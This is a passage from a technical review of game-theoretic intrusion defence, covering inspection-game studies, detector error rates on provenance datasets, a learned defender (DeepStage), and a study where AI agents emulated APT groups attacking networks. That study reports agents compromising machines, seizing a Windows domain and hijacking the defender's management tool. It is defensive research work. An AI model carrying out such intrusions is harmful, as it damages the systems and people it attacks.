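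The study leaves out rates above 0.5 because the theorem rules them out, although a defender could inspect more often whenever only one flow is at the cut. Against this attacker, a defender could also do better than inspecting equally at both nodes. Thirteen paths can't divide evenly between two nodes, so one node must lie on at least seven of them. A defender who always inspected there would check at least 54% of malicious flows, compared with 50% at $\theta = 0.5$. Equal rates are meant to give an attacker who learns the defender's habits nothing to exploit, but the simulation doesn't include such an attacker.

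### Moving the traps

The second study compares the minimum cut with another cut and with traps at nodes outside the cut. The rewards and losses cancel, so the gap between the two players' payoffs gives the average inspection cost:

| Error rates | Traps | Attacker's payoff | Inspection cost | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FN = 0.2, FP = 0 | Minimum cut | 226 | 7 | −233 |
| | Another cut | 234 | 367 | −601 |
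| | Outside the cut | 424 | 1,449 | −1,873 |
| FN = 0.2, FP = 0.2 | Minimum cut | 274 | 6 | −280 |
| | Another cut | 768 | 216 | −984 |
| | Outside the cut | 928 | 667 | −1,595 |

Without false alarms, the two cuts do about equally well against the attacker, and nearly all of the difference in the defender's payoff comes from inspection cost. A minimum cut has the lowest inspection cost by definition, so this result was almost certain in advance. With false alarms, about 70% of the difference comes from counting a false alarm as a full win for the attacker, which penalises a defender who inspects more.

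Neither alternative takes cost into account. A defender who simply avoided busy nodes would have been a tougher comparison for the game's strategy. On the other hand, testing against a random attacker probably makes the alternatives look better than they are. An attacker who adapted would gain little against the minimum cut, where detection is about equally likely on every path, but might find a much safer path past the alternatives' traps.

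### The game against expert rules

The third study compares the game's solution with a list of expert-written rules that flag actions such as reading password files, writing to system directories and changing file permissions. The rules place traps at six nodes in the study's graph, and the recorded attack crosses three of them. Under the game's solution, the defender inspects the attack only once, at sudo, and does so with certainty because there is only one tagged flow. The false-negative rate is 0.2 and the false-positive rate is 0. The defender gets 1 for a capture and −1 for a successful attack.

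An inspection costs $c$ times the share of all flows that pass through the node. This share is 0.0057 at sudo, and 0.1672 and 0.0162 at the other two nodes. If errors are independent, one inspection catches the attacker with probability 0.8 and three with probability 0.992, so the defender's payoffs are

$$U_{\text{game}} = 0.600 - 0.0057\,c, \qquad U_{\text{rules}} = 0.984 - 0.1890\,c.$$

The rules do better than the game's solution until the inspection cost $c$ reaches about 2.1, or 2.3 if the defender stops inspecting after a detection. This fits the plot by Moothedath and colleagues, which runs from $c = 0$ to 10. They report that the rules do better when inspections cost little and the game's solution does better as the cost rises.

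The result is a problem for the theorem because the rules win when inspections cost little compared with the stakes, which is the condition its proof assumes. The rules can win only because repeated inspections give new chances of detection, which the proof's formula leaves out.

The rules' main weakness is a single expensive trap, at a command shell that handles about 17% of all flows. A defender who dropped it and kept the other two would catch 96% of attacks on this path:

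| Cost parameter $c$ | Game (one inspection) | Rules (three) | Rules without the busy node (two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.54 | −0.91 | 0.70 |

From about $c = 0.4$ to the end of the plot, two inspections beat both of the study's strategies. However, this choice relies on hindsight because it uses the attacker's actual path. An attacker who knew the rules could look for a path that avoids all their traps, but every path crosses the minimum cut. A fairer test would calculate the defender's payoff on each of the 13 paths and compare the worst results, which can be done exactly on a graph this small.

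### Error rates from real detectors

Moothedath and colleagues added the error rates to the recorded data themselves. Recent tests of detectors that work on system-log graphs give some idea of realistic values. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, tested several on four datasets from the same DARPA programme, choosing the alarm thresholds without using the test period. They compared neural networks with an allowlist, which flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in the training data. The allowlist's results were:

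| Dataset | FN per process | FP per process | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.99 | 0.0012 | 43% |
| FiveDirections | 0.96 | 0.0014 | 0.3% |
| Theia | 0.40 | 0.0024 | 18% |
| Trace | 0.18 | 0.0003 | 6% |

The allowlist had the best F1 score on all four datasets. This score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. Some neural networks raised fewer false alarms but detected even fewer attack processes. On Cadets, 88% of the alarms from a detector called Velox were real, but it missed over 99% of the attack processes.

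A more complex method did do better on Theia, whose logs describe processes much more completely than those of the other three datasets. At a lower threshold, Guerra and colleagues' own neural network reached an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.27 for the allowlist, and raised fewer false alarms. But they found this threshold by trying several on the test data, so a defender could not have known it in advance.

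These rates don't translate directly into the game's FN and FP, which are error rates for an inspected flow. On Cadets, the allowlist flagged about 15 of roughly 1,430 attack processes, an FN of 0.99 per process. But any one of the 15 could lead an investigator to the intrusion, so the chance of missing the whole attack may be far lower. A close inspection that replays the recorded activity should also be more accurate than an automatic scan of every process, so the measured rates probably describe the tagging stage better than the inspection stage.

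These results still show that the game's most important assumption is the starting probability that a flow is malicious. The Trace figures imply about 49 attack processes among 2.5 million, or roughly 2 in 100,000, the rate that Axelsson assumed. The allowlist found 40 of them and raised 660 false alarms. With the same error rates in a game with three flows, one of them malicious, a flagged flow would be malicious more than 99.9% of the time. The game's starting probability of one third is about 17,000 times the rate in Trace, while its test value of 0.2 for FP is about 80 to 700 times the measured rates. Under the game's rule that a false alarm ends the search, a defender who checked the Trace alarms in random order would lose at the first one 94% of the time.

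### How the counting changes the rates

Published error rates also depend on how researchers count. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined the detector ThreaTrace, whose reported precision on Cadets is 94%. Only seven of its 994 alarms were on nodes labelled as part of the attack. The reported figure also credits the detector with labelled nodes within two steps of an alarm, and ignores false alarms within two steps of a labelled node. A precision of 94% implies about 15 real alarms for every false one, but the strict count gives 141 false alarms for every real one.

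FP also depends on how the defender sets the detector's threshold. A common rule sets it at the highest score among $N$ benign nodes from a validation period. If benign scores have the same distribution later, a new benign node exceeds the threshold with probability $1/(N+1)$, so the amount of validation data determines the false-alarm rate. When Moon and colleagues gave one model less validation data, its median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464. A game that treats FN and FP as constants therefore leaves out the defender's choice of threshold.

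The results also depend on how many alerts the defender can handle. In one replay with a limit of ten, earlier alerts filled the queue and crowded out both alerts about the attack. An attacker could try to cause this by generating extra activity. In the 2020 game, the attacker can hide among benign flows but can't create more of them.

Moon and colleagues also qualify the finding that simple detectors match complex ones. Guerra and colleagues describe an earlier comparison which found that Velox could match or beat more complex systems on many DARPA datasets. Velox is meant to use only the properties of individual nodes, but Moon and colleagues found that an error in its code also gave it information about how many edges lead to each node. After they corrected the error, Velox still beat a more complex detector, Orthrus, on Theia but did worse on Cadets. So a simple detector can still compete,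 but the original results don't show that it can do so without information about the graph.

### Planning against a fixed attacker

Many automated defences treat the attacker as part of the environment instead of as a player. *DeepStage* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) is a recent example. Every five minutes, the system combines computer logs and network alerts into a graph. Neural networks then estimate how likely it is that there is no attack, or that an attack has reached each of six stages. The defender uses these estimates to choose among 29 actions, which range from normal monitoring, with a penalty of 0.01, to restoring a virtual machine from a saved copy, with a penalty of 0.90.

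The defender learns by trial and error from the reward

$$R = \alpha_k S - 0.1\,\beta_k C,$$

where $C$ is the cost of the action. $S$ is 1 if the attack falls back to an earlier stage, 0.5 if it stays where it is, and 0 if it advances. The weights $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ depend on the stage $k$.

Phan and colleagues want the weights to encourage disruptive responses late in an attack. In their typical settings, however, the two weights are nearly equal in every attack stage, so the balance between security and cost hardly changes. The weights also reward the defender more for letting the attacker remain in the data-theft stage (1.0 per step before costs) than for keeping the network free of attack (0.15). The test results suggest that the defender mostly didn't exploit this, but the problem resembles the one in the inspection game, where the defender would rather catch an attacker than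 not be attacked.

The test network had six virtual machines and a separate attacking machine. The attacks came from ten scripts in Caldera, a tool that imitates known attack techniques, and from random variations on them. Phan and colleagues compared DeepStage with a version without the stage weights and with a learning system based on a map of the network's vulnerabilities:

| Defender | Average F1 score | Attacks stopped before a critical stage |
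|---|---|---|
| DeepStage | 0.887 | 84.7% |
| Without stage weights | 0.797 | 76.7% |
| Vulnerability map | 0.728 | 68.5% |

The third system had only 11 possible actions, which may explain part of its lower score. Both alternatives also learned their strategies, so a comparison with a fixed rule, such as isolating a machine once the probability of an attack being at a late stage passes a threshold, would better show whether the learning is worthwhile.

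A defender who plans against a fixed attacker needs no estimate of the attacker's payoffs, and the method can handle many kinds of response on working machines. But the 84.7% figure applies only to attackers who follow these scripts. An attacker who knew how DeepStage estimates the stage could make a late attack look like an early one, or wait until the estimate fell. The emulation tests of belief-based defence are better in this respect because they train the defender against an attacker who also learns.

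### Attackers run by AI agents

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers that choose their own moves. In 20 trials, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 imitated five known APT groups, while other AI agents defended the network after a 30-minute head start. The attackers compromised 2 to 12 machines in each of the ten trials on a company network. In the ten trials on a military network divided into segments, they compromised only two machines, both in one trial after the defender's session had ended.

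Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout decided the outcome. This is plausible, but they tested only two networks, and the company network had preset passwords that gave access to many machines. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops such agents. Newer models are more capable, so the segmented network might not resist them.

The trials suggest that attackers can move faster than the games allow for. In one trial, the attacker took over eight machines and gained full control of the company's Windows domain, which manages its logins, within 84 minutes, and the defender never noticed. The turn-based game lets the defender inspect after every move, which is unrealistic against an attacker that can make many moves during one inspection. In the 2026 model, where the defender returns at random times, an attacker has a 13% chance of completing a five-step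 path at two steps per visit and a 78% chance at 20 steps per visit.

AI agents may also make attacks cheaper by letting one person run a campaign that used to need a skilled team. Balassone and colleagues argue that this is already possible, though they did not measure the savings. In FlipIt, if both sides start with equal costs and the attacker's cost then halves, the defender's share of control falls from 50% to 25%.

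The agents also did little to avoid detection. Some made tens of thousands of password guesses, and none disguised their network traffic or removed their traces, even when imitating groups known for stealth. Inspections can't deter an attacker who faces no penalty for capture. In the one-round inspection game, where a successful attack is worth 10 and inspections miss 20% of attacks, such an attacker would gain 2 on average even if the defender inspected every time. The penalty for capture has to be at least 2.5 before any inspection rate can deter the attack. A state agency running such agents may still fear exposure, so whether deterrence works depends on who runs them.

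Detection did not always stop the attack. The fastest detection took eight minutes, but the attacker in that trial still took over all 12 machines it attacked. The flow-tracking games treat a correct detection as the end of the attack, so they would greatly overestimate the defender's payoff here. In eight of the ten company trials, the attackers also took over Velociraptor, the defender's tool for managing computers, and used it to send commands. The most effective defence was to change the preset passwords on the security tools before the attack began. In the games, this would mean removing edges from the graph, but the flow-tracking models let the defender choose only how to watch existing edges.

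### When a game is worth the extra assumptions

The earlier example with the console (worth 2) and the key server (worth 1) shows what a defender gains or loses by planning for an attacker who adapts. Suppose past intruders attacked the console 60% of the time. A defender who expects this to continue should always inspect the console, for an average loss of 0.4. The equilibrium strategy inspects the console two-thirds of the time and loses 0.67 whatever the intruder does. But if the intruder notices that the defender always inspects the console, it will attack the key server every time, and the loss rises to 1. If $p$ is the probability that the intruder adapts in this way, the equilibrium strategy is better when

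$$0.4(1-p) + p > 0.67, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.44.$$

A game model is most useful when intruders can learn about the defence and have several routes to choose from. If every route passes through one node that the defender has the resources to inspect every time, a minimum-cut calculation is enough. A fixed set of rules may be better if the defender faces mostly automated attacks that don't react to the defence, or if inspections use so few resources that the defender can check the same flow several times.

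A zero-sum game needs only the defender's own losses and costs, plus reasonable error rates, to find a strategy with a guaranteed result. A nonzero-sum game also needs the attacker's gains and its penalty for capture, which are much harder to estimate. The extra effort is most worthwhile when the attacker can be deterred, for example when a spy agency would abandon an operation rather than risk exposure. The disadvantage of a zero-sum model is much smaller against an attacker with nothing to lose.
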